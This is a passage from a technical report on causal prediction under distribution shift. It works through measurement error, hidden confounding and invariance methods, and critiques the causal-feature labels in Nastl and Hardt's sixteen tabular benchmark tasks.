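A shift in a hidden confounder can produce all four kinds of shift, but finding all four doesn't show that there is a confounder. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the target's own mechanism differs between states. If household incomes also differ between states, all four shifts can appear in the data without any unmeasured common cause at the household level. All four could also result from a missing parent that is unrelated to the recorded features, or from features that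 some states measure less accurately than others.

Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders for several of the datasets. One suggestion was state economic policy, which could affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps. This is plausible, but if anything that differs between states counts as a confounder, the state itself qualifies whenever it affects both the features and the target's relation to them. Hidden confounding is then little more than another name for the shift. The narrower claim is that the relation between features and target stays the same once the confounder is known, and none of the tests on real data examined this.

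The success of XGBoost doesn't establish that there is a hidden confounder. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, that methods like XGBoost find groups of cases within which predictions are robust to hidden confounding. They also mention other explanations that researchers have given for this success, including lower variance and better feature selection, which would apply just as well without a confounder.

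A more direct test would be to measure a suspected confounder, such as household wealth, in several states. If adding it to the model made the relation between features and target nearly the same everywhere, that would support the narrower claim. Better accuracy alone would not, because wealth could also improve accuracy if it were an ordinary missing parent.

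## Causes measured only through noisy proxies

Household wealth is hard to measure, so survey researchers often ask about income instead. Income is sometimes a poor proxy, since a retired couple with large savings may report very little income. Similarly, years of high blood pressure damage the heart, but a patient's record may contain only a single reading, taken just after the patient climbed the stairs.

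In the causal graph, long-term blood pressure has one arrow into heart damage and another into the reading, but the reading has no arrow into heart damage. An analyst who lists "blood pressure" as a parent of heart damage is right about the biology, but the column in the data contains the reading, which is not a parent.

### The relation changes although the mechanism does not

Let X be long-term pressure, Y a score for heart damage and W the reading, with

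Y = X + e

W = X + u

X, e and u are independent and have mean zero in training. X and e have variance 1, and the measurement error u has variance 0.5. Someone who knew X could predict Y with a risk of 1. The excess risk is whatever a predictor adds to that. If the prediction is bW, its error is

Y − bW = (1 − b)X − bu + e

and the excess risk is (1 − b)²E[X²] + 0.5b².

The best slope in training is 2/3, with an excess risk of 1/3. The slope is below 1 because a high reading is often partly due to chance, an effect known as attenuation or regression dilution.

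If everyone's long-term pressure shifts by m, the excess risk becomes 1/3 + m²/9. If the variance of X rises to 4 instead, the best slope becomes 8/9, because more of the variation in readings now reflects real differences between patients. A reading of 3 then predicts a damage score of 2.67, compared with 2 in training. The relation between W and Y has changed even though the effect of pressure on the heart and the accuracy of the cuff have stayed the same.

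A slope of 1 removes X from the error, so its excess risk stays at 0.5 however pressure shifts. It beats a slope of 2/3 once |m| exceeds about 1.22. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) derives the best compromise for shifts of limited size in a model of the same form. If the mean square of X can rise to K, the slope with the lowest worst-case risk is K/(K + 0.5). For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, K is 5 and the slope is 0.91. Its worst-case excess risk is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a slope of 1 and 0.78 for a slope of 2/3.

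The excess risk and the added error from a shift both depend on the reading's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true variable, which is 2/3 here. With a reliability of 0.9, the excess risk would be 0.1 and a shift would add 0.01m². With a reliability of 0.5, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.25m². Averaging four readings with independent errors would raise the reliability from 2/3 to 8/9.

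### New patients or a new cuff

Blood pressure readings may be higher in another hospital because its patients have higher blood pressure or because its cuffs read too high. Researchers who study clinical prediction models use the term "predictor measurement heterogeneity" for a difference in how hospitals measure a feature. Such a difference requires a different correction from a shift in the cause, which here is blood pressure itself.

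Oberst and colleagues show that when the analyst knows the new mean of the cause, the best predictor also needs a new intercept. In the blood-pressure model, the new intercept adds one third of the change in the mean reading to every prediction. This adjustment, labelled recentring in the table, requires readings from the new hospital but no outcomes.

| What changes | Excess risk, slope 2/3 | Excess risk, slope 1 | Excess risk, slope 2/3 with recentring |
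|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Patients' pressure rises by m | 0.33 + 0.11m² | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Cuffs read too high by c | 0.33 + 0.44c² | 0.5 + c² | 0.33 + c² |
| The variance of pressure rises from 1 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| The variance of the error rises from 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Recentring fully corrects for a rise in patients' pressure, but makes the predictions worse if faulty cuffs caused the change in readings. The slope of 1 has the same weakness. A faulty cuff intervenes on the reading, and the reading does not cause heart damage, so only a slope of zero protects against every such fault. That slope has an excess risk of 1 in training and 1 + m² when patients' pressure shifts.

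The hospital cannot tell from the readings alone which change has occurred, because either one would raise their mean by 1. The outcomes can help, because average heart damage should also rise by 1 if patients' pressure has risen by 1, but a faulty cuff leaves it unchanged. The hospital could also check some patients with an accurate device.

Changes in the spread of readings are easier to attribute to either true blood pressure or measurement error. If each patient has two readings with independent errors, the covariance between the readings equals the variance of true pressure, and the rest of the variance in a single reading is error. Repeated readings with the same faulty cuff would not reveal a constant bias, because the bias affects them all equally.

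Even improving the measurement can make an old model unsuitable. If a hospital measured long-term pressure without error, the best slope would be 1. The old slope of 2/3 would understate the risk of patients with high pressure, and the model's excess risk would be 0.11 instead of zero.

These calculations assume that the error is unrelated to the target. The assumption fails if, for example, people with lung disease recall their past smoking more fully than healthy people do. The record of smoking is then partly an effect of the disease.

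### Why other features start to help

Suppose salt intake, A, affects heart damage only by raising blood pressure, X, and that X = A + v, where A and v are independent and each has variance 0.5. If the clinic recorded X exactly, adding salt intake would not improve the predictions. If it records only a noisy reading, W, the best fit using both salt intake and the reading is (A + W)/2, which lowers the excess risk from 0.33 to 0.25.

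If people eat more salt, the target and the prediction rise by the same amount, so the excess risk stays at 0.25. If pressure rises by m for another reason, such as stress, the excess risk is 0.25 + 0.25m², which grows faster with m than when the reading is used alone. Including salt intake therefore protects the prediction against shifts that come through salt but increases the harm from other shifts.

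Measurement noise in the cause also increases the weight on effects of the target. If breathlessness is C = Y + n, where n has variance 1, the best fit gives C a weight of 0.5 when X is recorded exactly. When the noisy reading W replaces X, the best fit is 2W/7 + 4C/7, so the weight on C rises to 0.57. The risks in the table include the variance of e.

| Features used | Risk in training | After pressure shifts by m | After breathlessness shifts by d |
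|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1.33 | 1.33 + 0.11m² | 1.33 |
| Reading and breathlessness | 0.57 | 0.57 + 0.02m² | 0.57 + 0.33d² |
| True pressure and breathlessness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25d² |

As with the missing asbestos record, an effect of the target partly makes up for what the analyst doesn't know about the cause. So a predictor that uses all the features can outperform one that uses only the recorded causes, even when the analyst has identified the right causes and one of them shifts.

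### When an invariance test rejects the true cause

With a noisy record, the set containing only the true parent can fail the test that invariant causal prediction (ICP) applies.

Suppose average blood pressure differs by 1 between two towns with equal numbers of patients. Regressing damage on the reading in the pooled data gives a slope of 0.71, and the mean residuals of the two towns differ by 0.29. With 400 patients per town, a test that compares these means at the 5% level would detect the difference, and so reject the reading, about 95% of the time. The rejection is correct, because the relation between reading and damage does differ between the towns, but it would be wrong to conclude that blood pressure is not a cause.

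If the towns differ only in salt intake, ICP returns salt and leaves out blood pressure, just as it returned advertising instead of smoking when poverty was hidden.

Noise can also undermine ICP's guarantee against false causes. Suppose the towns differ in pressure for reasons unrelated to salt, and the only recorded features are the reading and breathlessness. Using both features reduces the difference in mean residuals to 0.12. With 400 patients per town, the pair would be the only set to pass in about a third of samples, and ICP would then report breathlessness as a cause of heart damage, even though ICP's nominal error rate is 5%. With much more data, the pair would fail too, and ICP would return nothing.

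Geneticists face the same problem when they use a genetic variant to test whether one gene regulates another. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* considers a variant that affects gene B through the true activity of gene A, which the laboratory records with error. The variant and gene B stay correlated even when A's recorded activity is held fixed, so a test that requires them to be independent misses real regulation.

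### False links in discovered graphs

Measurement error also misleads discovery algorithms such as PC, because holding a noisy record of a variable fixed can leave a dependence that holding the variable itself fixed would remove. In epidemiology, *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure* likewise notes that adjusting for a mismeasured variable only partially blocks a path in a causal graph.

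Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, calculate how much dependence remains in a linear model. Two variables are related only through a third, and each has a correlation of ρ with it. If γ² is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the true third variable, the partial correlation between the outer two given the noisy record is

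γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²)

Zhang and colleagues derive this for a common cause of two variables, but it also applies to a chain. In the chain from salt to pressure to heart damage, ρ² and γ² are both 0.5, so the partial correlation is 0.25 instead of zero. A test at the 5% level would detect it 80% of the time with about 125 patients. PC would then keep a false link between salt and damage, and more data would make this error more likely. Salt is not a direct cause of the damage, but it does improve predictions when the measurement of pressure is noisy.

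In *Improving Bayesian Network Structure Learning in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Liu, Constantinou and Guo (2020) use simulated data from the Asia graph, in which smoking affects breathlessness only through other variables, including bronchitis. With 10,000 records and no measurement error, a version of the PC algorithm did not link smoking directly to breathlessness. When 5% of the bronchitis records were wrong, it incorrectly added that link.

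Liu and colleagues also simulated 50 random networks, each with 20 yes-or-no variables and 10,000 records. With a 10% error rate on every variable, four algorithms tended to produce too many triangles, or sets of three variables all linked to each other. Score-based algorithms were more sensitive to the errors than PC. Scheines and Ramsey had earlier studied Gaussian measurement error in *Measurement Error and Causal Discovery* (2017). According to Liu and colleagues, they found that even minor error could considerably reduce the accuracy of FGES, a fast version of greedy equivalence search.

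The researchers chose the amount of error in these simulations, so the results don't show how common false links are in real records. Liu and colleagues treat triangles as a warning sign and propose a correction that looks for links to remove. The correction improved the graphs from all four algorithms in their tests, but a triangle can also be part of the true graph.

Measurement error can also reverse arrows in the inferred causal graph. In an example from *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018), exercise burns calories, which leads to weight loss. If the calorie measurements are noisy enough, they may appear independent of exercise given weight loss. A researcher could then conclude that losing weight causes people to burn calories.

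Measurement error can make the Steiger test in genetics infer the wrong causal direction. The test infers that trait x causes trait y if a genetic variant known to affect x correlates more strongly with x than with y. Suppose x does cause y, and the variant's true correlations are 0.20 with x and 0.16 with y. If the measurement of x has a reliability of 0.5, its correlation with the variant falls to 0.14, and the test infers that y causes x. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* therefore recommends recalculating the result across the possible amounts of measurement error.

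Measurement error can also mislead LiNGAM, which infers direction from noise that is not normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues show that regressing an effect on a noisy record of its cause can leave residuals that depend on the record, whereas LiNGAM assumes independence. But the error variance in their illustration is about twice that of the true variable. *Pairwise Measures of Causal Direction in the Epidemiology of Sleep Problems*, citing earlier work, describes measures of causal direction between two variables as quite robust against measurement error. Moderate measurement error may therefore do little harm when the other assumptions hold, at least with two variables.

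### Correcting the tests

Zhang and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows the variance of each error can subtract these variances from the covariance matrix and run PC or GES on the result. In the blood-pressure example, subtracting 0.5 from the variance of the reading makes the partial correlation between salt and damage zero, as it should be. But analysts rarely know the error variances. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, does not solve the problem, because it cannot recover the graph among the unmeasured true variables.

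*An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* uses the data to estimate an upper bound on the error variance, then uses that bound to correct the independence tests. Other methods use the shape of the distributions. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) describes one earlier result of this kind as theoretically correct but far from achievable in practice.

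*Conditional Independent Test in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2025) criticises the 2022 method for requiring at least two recorded variables for each hidden one. Its method, PC-ME, replaces PC's ordinary correlations with higher-order statistics, which normally distributed error does not affect. PC-ME outperformed existing approaches in the paper's experiments. It requires linear effects, causes that are not normally distributed and measurement errors that are normally distributed, so it would not help in the blood-pressure model if true blood pressure were normally distributed.

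### The causal Dantzig

Data from several environments may let an analyst recover the causal slope without knowing the error variance. *Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) replaces ICP's condition with a weaker one called inner-product invariance. This condition requires the average product of each feature and the prediction error to be the same in every environment, but not necessarily zero.

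In the blood-pressure model, the true slope of 1 gives

E[W(Y − W)] = E[(X + u)(e − u)] = −0.5

This equals minus the error variance and does not depend on the distribution of X. For one feature and two environments, the causal Dantzig computes the slope by dividing the change in E[WY] by the change in E[W²]. The table compares a training environment with several possible second environments.

| Second environment | Change in E[WY] | Change in E[W²] | Estimated slope |
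|---|---|---|---|
| The variance of pressure rises from 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, and the error variance rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Only the error variance rises, from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The method therefore tolerates noisy measurement, but not a change in the amount of noise. In the last row, it attributes the change to pressure and finds that pressure has no effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues require the errors in the features to have the same distribution in all environments. The error in the target may vary, as long as it averages zero and is independent of everything else.

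The method also assumes that effects are linear and that environments differ through additive changes to the features, not to the target. It allows hidden confounding if the resulting covariance between features and target noise is the same in every environment. It can identify every coefficient only if each feature changes directly in at least one environment. If some features don't, the solution still has the same error distribution under new additive changes of any size, provided they affect only features that changed in training.

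The method can also require a lot of data. In simulations with two features and hidden confounders, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but their average width was 65.8 with 50 observations, 4.1 with 100 and 0.18 with 1,000. For comparison, the true coefficients were 0 and 1.

Recovering the causal slope does not always improve predictions. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that attenuation does not matter when predicting from the noisy record. This holds as long as the population and the measurement stay the same. After a shift in patients' pressure, the causal slope of 1 predicts better than the attenuated slope only if the shift is larger than 1.22.

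### Noisy anchors and two proxies

Oberst and colleagues study anchor regression when the analyst has only a noisy record of the anchor, the outside influence whose shifts the method guards against. They call this version proxy anchor regression.

For a single anchor with variance 1 and a penalty of γ, the guarantee covers shifts with a mean square of up to 1 + (γ − 1)r, where r is the reliability of the proxy. With γ = 8, a reliability of 0.5 lowers the largest covered shift from 2.8 standard deviations to 2.1. Raising γ to 15 would restore the protection, but the analyst has to know the reliability to choose that value, and generally can't determine it from a single proxy. Oberst and colleagues give an example where the same data are compatible with any reliability from 0.06 to 1.

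When some anchors are measured less reliably than others, noise can make the predictor favour the wrong features. In one simulation, one hidden anchor affected the causes of the target and another affected its effects. The measurements of the second anchor were much noisier, so the effects appeared less sensitive to shifts than they were. Proxy anchor regression therefore gave these anticausal features more weight than the causal ones.

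A second proxy can correct this. For a single proxy W and prediction error R, the penalty is based on

E[RW]² / E[W²]

The noise in W increases the denominator and makes the penalty too small. With another proxy Z of the same anchor, the analyst can use

E[RW]E[RZ] / E[WZ]

The errors in the proxies W and Z are independent, so neither contributes to the denominator. With unlimited data, using both proxies gives the same guarantee as recording the anchor exactly. In the simulation, using both moved weight from the anticausal features to the causal ones. With several anchors, both sets of proxies must reflect every anchor. Two measurements of advertising, for example, provide no information about factory closures.

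Oberst and colleagues also tested their methods on air pollution in five Chinese cities. They trained on three seasons and predicted the fourth, using temperature as a proxy during training only. In 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season, validation on the training seasons set the extra penalty in proxy anchor regression to zero, making it identical to ordinary regression. In the other nine, the average squared error was 0.537 for ordinary regression, 0.531 for proxy anchor regression, and 0.525 for a version that also used the average and variance of temperature in the new season.

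The researchers then added noise to temperature to create two proxies, each with a reliability of 0.9. Proxy anchor regression still had an error of 0.531, whether it used one proxy or two. Because so little noise was added, this result is only weak evidence of how much a second proxy would help when the first is poor.

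## Whether mislabelled causes explain the results on sixteen real prediction tasks

When the recorded causes are noisy, confounded or incomplete, a predictor that uses all features can do better than one limited to those causes. The all-feature predictor also did at least as well in a large comparison on real data by Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets whose training and test data belong to different domains. In the income task, the test data come from New England and the training data from the rest of the United States.

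In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature were at least as accurate in the new domain, within error bars, as predictors that used only features labelled causal. In seven tasks, the predictors that used every feature also lost significantly less accuracy in the move to the new domain. The causal-feature predictor lost less accuracy only for hospital mortality, where it gave the majority answer for every patient. Some differences were small. For diabetes, the feature sets gave accuracies within about one percentage point of each other in the new domain.

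If many of the labels are wrong, these results reveal little about predictors that use the real causes.

### The labelling rules

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by judgement, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

- A **causal** feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- The **arguably causal** features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the target but may respond to it, and features that plausibly, but not certainly, affect it.
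- An **anticausal** feature is one that the target almost certainly affects, where the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, the target is whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes. The training data cover white respondents to a US health survey, and the test data cover all other respondents.

| Label | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes |
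| Arguably causal, besides those four (13) | Body mass index, income, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, time since last check-up and others |
| Anticausal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since last cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, current health insurance |
| None of these (2) | State, year of the survey |

Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The strict causal list therefore leaves out one of the best-known causes of the disease. Nastl and Hardt accept this risk of omission errors to avoid inclusion errors. The longer list is meant to cover every recorded parent, so it is more likely to contain effects.

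The sizes of the lists vary greatly between tasks.

| Task | All features | Causal | Arguably causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 4 | 15 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 4 | 17 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 5 | 39 |
| College completion | 118 | 11 | 34 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 |

For sepsis, the arguably causal list includes every feature except the hospital, so it is a poor test of what happens when a predictor leaves out non-causes.

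The figure of 7,491 for hospital mortality makes the list look more uneven than it is, because each of 104 clinical measurements takes up 72 columns. The data record three things for each of 24 hours: the average value, whether staff took the measurement, and the time since they last did. The arguably causal list covers 20 of these measurements. The strict list contains only age, sex, ethnicity, and height and weight on arrival, which give almost no information about why a patient is in intensive care, so it almost certainly omits some causes. In seven of the 16 tasks, predictors based on the task's strict list did little more than give the majority answer.

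### Labels that look wrong

Some labels are doubtful even under Nastl and Hardt's own rules. In the task of predicting whether a person with a low income has public health insurance, they don't count the state of residence as even arguably causal. But US states set many of the eligibility rules for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so the state is probably a parent. When Nastl and Hardt removed the state from the full set of features, accuracy in the new domain fell significantly. They suggest that the state carries information about economic conditions, but a parent missing from their causal set explains the drop at least as well.

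The ASSISTments task probably has the opposite error. The target is whether a student using an online learning tool solves a problem on the first attempt, and the causal list includes the total number of attempts. A student who succeeds at once has little reason to try again, so this number is largely an effect of the target. The number of hints is partly a cause and partly an effect, because the tool marks an answer as wrong if the student asks for a hint first, but students can also ask for hints after a wrong answer.

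Health insurance in the diabetes task could be either a cause or an effect of the target. Nastl and Hardt call it anticausal because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured. But the target is a diagnosis, and insured people may be more likely to get tested.

Some evidence suggests that the labels are better than arbitrary. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) treated the causal labels as correct on six of these tasks. Their algorithm builds a short list of yes-or-no rules, rejecting any that fail a test of invariance between two domains. With ten rules, it selected more labelled causes than the same kind of algorithm without the test in four of the six tasks. It also selected more than a random choice would in four tasks. Godon and colleagues warn that these real data probably violate the method's assumptions. With the test, prediction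 error was the same for food stamps and higher in the other five tasks, for example 32% instead of 27% for income. These errors come from random splits of the data, so they don't measure accuracy in a new domain.

### Changing the labels

If mislabelled causes explain the main result, a different subset of the recorded features should predict better in the new domain than the full set. Nastl and Hardt searched for such a subset in several ways.

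| Change | Error that it imitates | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the causal list | A non-parent labelled causal | 16 |
| Add one feature to the arguably causal list | A parent left off the list | 11 |
| Draw 500 random subsets of all features | Any combination of errors | 14 |

ASSISTments was the only task in which any shortened causal list was more accurate in the new domain than the full set. Accuracy stayed similar or improved when a feature was added to the arguably causal list. Of the 7,000 random subsets, only a few in ASSISTments did significantly better than the full set.

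Adding one feature is a weak test in some tasks, such as childhood lead, where it produces the full set. Nastl and Hardt also didn't remove features one at a time from the arguably causal list, where effects are most likely to have been included by mistake.

Changing one label at a time can't correct several errors. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each label is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A list of 25 labels then has two or more mistakes about 73% of the time.

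The random subsets can correct several errors at once, but 500 is only 0.0015% of the roughly 33.5 million subsets of 25 features. This percentage understates the power of the test, because a subset only has to include the parents and exclude the effects whose mechanisms shift. Other non-causes can stay in, since they do little harm in large samples.

These estimates assume that each feature has an even chance of entering a subset. With three parents and two shifting effects, one subset in 32 is suitable, so 500 draws would contain about 16. With five parents and six shifting effects, only one in 2,048 is suitable, and 500 draws would have about a 22% chance of including at least one. The test would therefore probably find a simple correction but could easily miss a complicated one. A suitable subset would also have to beat the full set by a statistically significant margin.

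No subset can include a cause that the dataset doesn't record. The 25 features in the diabetes task don't include age, for example, although the disease is much more common among older people. Every predictor in that task therefore lacks a probable causal parent.

In ASSISTments, the subsets that beat the full set all lacked the feature recording which skill a problem tests, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt consider this feature one of the clearest causes in their study, so the exception does not support causal predictors. The mix of skills differs considerably between the roughly 700 training schools and the ten test schools. Leaving the feature out may have helped because the model had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are, in which case even a true parent can make predictions worse.

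### What the discovery algorithms returned

Nastl and Hardt also ran PC and FCI on 14 tasks, and ICP on the six that had enough data from several domains. PC returned parents in four tasks, and FCI and ICP in one each. The table shows PC's results.

| Task | Parents according to PC | Nastl and Hardt's label |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | High blood pressure | Anticausal |
| Food stamps | Presence and age of children | Arguably causal |
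| | Public health coverage | None |
| Income | Age | Causal |
| | Occupation, weekly working hours | Arguably causal |
| | Insurance through an employer | None |
| Unemployment | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | Having worked last week | Anticausal |

Five of the nine reported parents are on the arguably causal list, and two are features that Nastl and Hardt consider effects. Having worked last week is an especially implausible cause of unemployment because it nearly restates the target. Nastl and Hardt describe this feature as the number of weeks worked in the past year, which would also be an effect of unemployment. FCI's only reported parent was high blood pressure, again for diabetes.

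The way they prepared the data may have contributed to these poor results. Because standard independence tests require all variables to be of one type, they divided each continuous variable into five groups. People in the same age group still differ in age, so holding the group fixed doesn't fully hold age fixed. As with a noisy measurement, this can make PC keep false links, which can prevent it from finding directions. The income data used for discovery had 121,154 records, enough to detect even slight leftover dependence.

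A different algorithm, DAS, needed too much memory for the full data, so Nastl and Hardt ran it on 1,000 records from each of three tasks. It found no parents for diabetes or income, and the only parent it found for unemployment was being born in South Dakota.

Predictors based on the discovered parents were always less accurate than those based on the arguably causal list, so the algorithms didn't provide a better list. They also made too many apparent mistakes to confirm the existing one.

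### The argument from concept shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the labels, or the assumptions behind them, are at fault. They examined three tasks with large gaps between the causal and all-feature predictors (income, public health coverage and voting), using Nastl and Hardt's plots of a measure of concept shift for each feature.

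Many of the features that shifted most were labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the public coverage task. Many features without a causal label shifted little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues reason that causal mechanisms should stay the same across domains, so the large shifts must come from wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking each feature's stability before putting it on a list.

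But the theory guarantees invariance only given all the parents together, not given each parent separately. In the earlier shipyard example, smoking is a true parent and there is no hidden confounder, yet smoking alone shows concept shift because asbestos exposure differs between towns. Selecting only features that are stable on their own would wrongly exclude smoking.

The measure is also a problem. Nastl and Hardt used the Fréchet dataset distance from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The method passes training and test inputs through a reference neural network classifier and compares the distributions of the network's internal values. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) describes it the same way. If the same network processes both sets of inputs, the distance can be large just because the inputs differ. For example, if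 one internal value is the amount smoked, a tobacco tax changes its distribution without changing the relation between smoking and disease.

The published totals fit this concern. Across the 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this measure of concept shift and Nastl and Hardt's measure of covariate shift is 0.86. Some tasks may really have large shifts of both kinds, and both measures may depend on the scale of the features. The totals for concept shift range from 0.01 for childhood lead to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care, so their absolute size means little. The plots for single features are harder to interpret because the script that produced them is unpublished.

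The public coverage task splits people into two domains by whether they have a disability, which also affects the plots. The census derives disability status from questions about difficulties such as poor vision, so nobody in the domain without a disability reports a vision difficulty. The vision feature therefore has to differ between the domains, whether or not it is a cause.

A method that considers the features jointly would suit this question better. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* proposes one that looks for a small set of shifted features to explain a model's loss of performance. But a true parent could still appear in that set because the target's mechanism had changed.

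### The synthetic experiment

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which a causal predictor wins. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the feature that they call causal, r is a group of features that they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. They set s to 1 in training and to either 1 or −1 in the test data. The all-feature predictor was better when s stayed at 1, and the predictor based on x alone was better when s changed to −1.

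Suppose r is independent of x, all variables have mean zero and b·r has variance 1. With unlimited training data, the all-feature predictor has a risk of 1 + (1 − s)² in the test domain, and the predictor based on x has a risk of 1 + s². At s = −1, these risks are 5 and 2. The predictor based on x is better only if s is below 0.5, which means the relation between r and the target has to lose more than half its strength.

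However, r appears in the equation that generates y, so its features are direct causes by this report's definition, and changing s changes the target's mechanism. The predictor that Machlanski and colleagues call causal therefore uses an incomplete parent set. The experiment shows that dropping features can help when their relation to the target reverses, but it doesn't show an advantage for the true parents.

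### Which explanation fits best

Wrong labels probably account for much of the strict list's poor performance. Within error bars, the arguably causal list did at least as well as the strict list in all 16 tasks, which is what we would expect if the strict list left out many causal parents. But wrong labels are a weaker explanation for why no random subset of features significantly beat the full set in any task other than ASSISTments.

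In some tasks, labelling every recorded feature correctly still wouldn't restore invariance. The hypertension task trains on underweight and normal-weight people and tests on overweight and obese people. Nastl and Hardt describe obesity as a risk factor for hypertension, but body mass index is not among the 18 features, so a probable parent is missing and differs completely between the domains. In the public health insurance task, a disability can itself qualify a person for coverage, so the relation between the recorded features and coverage probably differs between people with and without disabilities.

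Nastl and Hardt also point out that social scientists generally don't expect causal relations to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. Such differences can remove the advantage of the true parents, but they don't by themselves explain why additional features help.

Five tasks had anticausal features, and adding these to the causal or arguably causal list improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in the training domain, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. Features that predict poorly alone can still help when combined with others, as cough did when a tax reduced smoking in the invented towns. An effect can also make up for a missing cause, and Reddy and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra features to hidden confounding.

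Mild shifts would produce the same pattern even if the causes were labelled correctly. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt applied shifts of increasing strength to the target, the features or the confounders. The predictor using all features was the most accurate except under strong shifts that affected only the anticausal features, where the predictor using causal features did better.

They also suggest that the domains may be reweighted versions of one another, so that the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. The best classifier does stay the same if the weights depend only on the recorded features. If the weights also depend on the target, the probability of the target given the features can change, and so can the best classifier.

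The full set's advantage seems most likely to come from mild shifts and missing causes together, with wrong labels making the strict list look worse than a correct one would. The results don't show how much each contributes. They also measure accuracy under the one shift in each task, whereas the minimax result concerns the worst of many possible shifts.

Nastl and Hardt mention a medical example where causal reasoning might help more. Researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, who could be treated at home. Patients with asthma appeared to have a low risk, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. Sending them home would deprive them of that treatment. Restricting the model to causes of death would not necessarily prevent this mistake, because a model that included asthma but left out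 the treatment would still rate these patients as low risk.

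## Tests that can expose a wrong parent set

Nastl and Hardt labelled causes mainly by judgement, but an analyst who doesn't know the true graph can also run several checks on a parent set before using it. Each check detects only some mistakes.

### Independences that a graph implies

In a causal graph without hidden common causes, holding a variable's parents fixed makes it independent of everything it does not affect. Suppose an analyst mistakes cough for a cause and draws arrows from smoking, asbestos exposure and cough into the disease. In this graph, none of the three features has a parent or affects another, so they should be mutually independent.

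The data contradict a graph that implies smoking and cough are uncorrelated. Suppose severity is smoking plus asbestos plus noise, and cough is severity plus noise. In this linear model, smoking and cough have a correlation of 0.5. With about 30 patients, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting that correlation and rejecting the graph.

The rejection shows which pair of variables the graph wrongly treats as independent, but not which arrow is wrong. Reversing the arrow between cough and disease would correct the graph, but adding arrows from smoking and asbestos to cough would also remove the conflict, while leaving cough in the parent set. The only independence the graph would then imply is between smoking and asbestos, which is true. In general, a graph with more arrows implies fewer independences, and a saturated graph implies none, so independence tests can't reject it.

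These tests can also miss an unrecorded parent. Suppose asbestos exposure also causes the disease, but nobody records it. The graph smoking → disease → cough implies only that smoking and cough are independent given the disease. That is still true, so the graph passes. A wrong graph can also pass because of the type of test used. Kugler and colleagues construct a system in which two variables are dependent but uncorrelated, so a graph that wrongly makes them independent would pass a correlation test.

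### Adding arrows to an expert's graph

In *Causal diagrams, expert opinion and structure learning*, Oates, Kasza and colleagues (2016) propose a procedure called vetting, which uses data to extend an expert's graph. One version modifies the PC algorithm so that it can delete only links the expert did not draw. The resulting graph contains every arrow the expert drew and any others that the data seem to require.

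Vetting can correct a graph only if adding arrows is enough. If the expert forgot the arrow from recorded asbestos exposure to the disease, vetting can add it. Oates and colleagues call such a graph weakly incorrect. They call a graph strongly incorrect if adding arrows cannot make it contain the true graph, as when an arrow points the wrong way. With perfect tests, the modified PC algorithm would not change the graph that has cough as a parent of the disease. It would find smoking and cough independent given the disease and leave them unlinked, but it could not reverse the expert's arrow from cough to the disease.

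In data on 9,000 Australian men, the odds ratio for death associated with a large waist was 2.08 without adjustment, 1.53 with the expert's adjustment set and 1.51 with the set from the vetted graph. The agreement between the last two is reassuring only if the expert drew no false arrows and included all the necessary variables.

### Comparing a graph with relabelled copies

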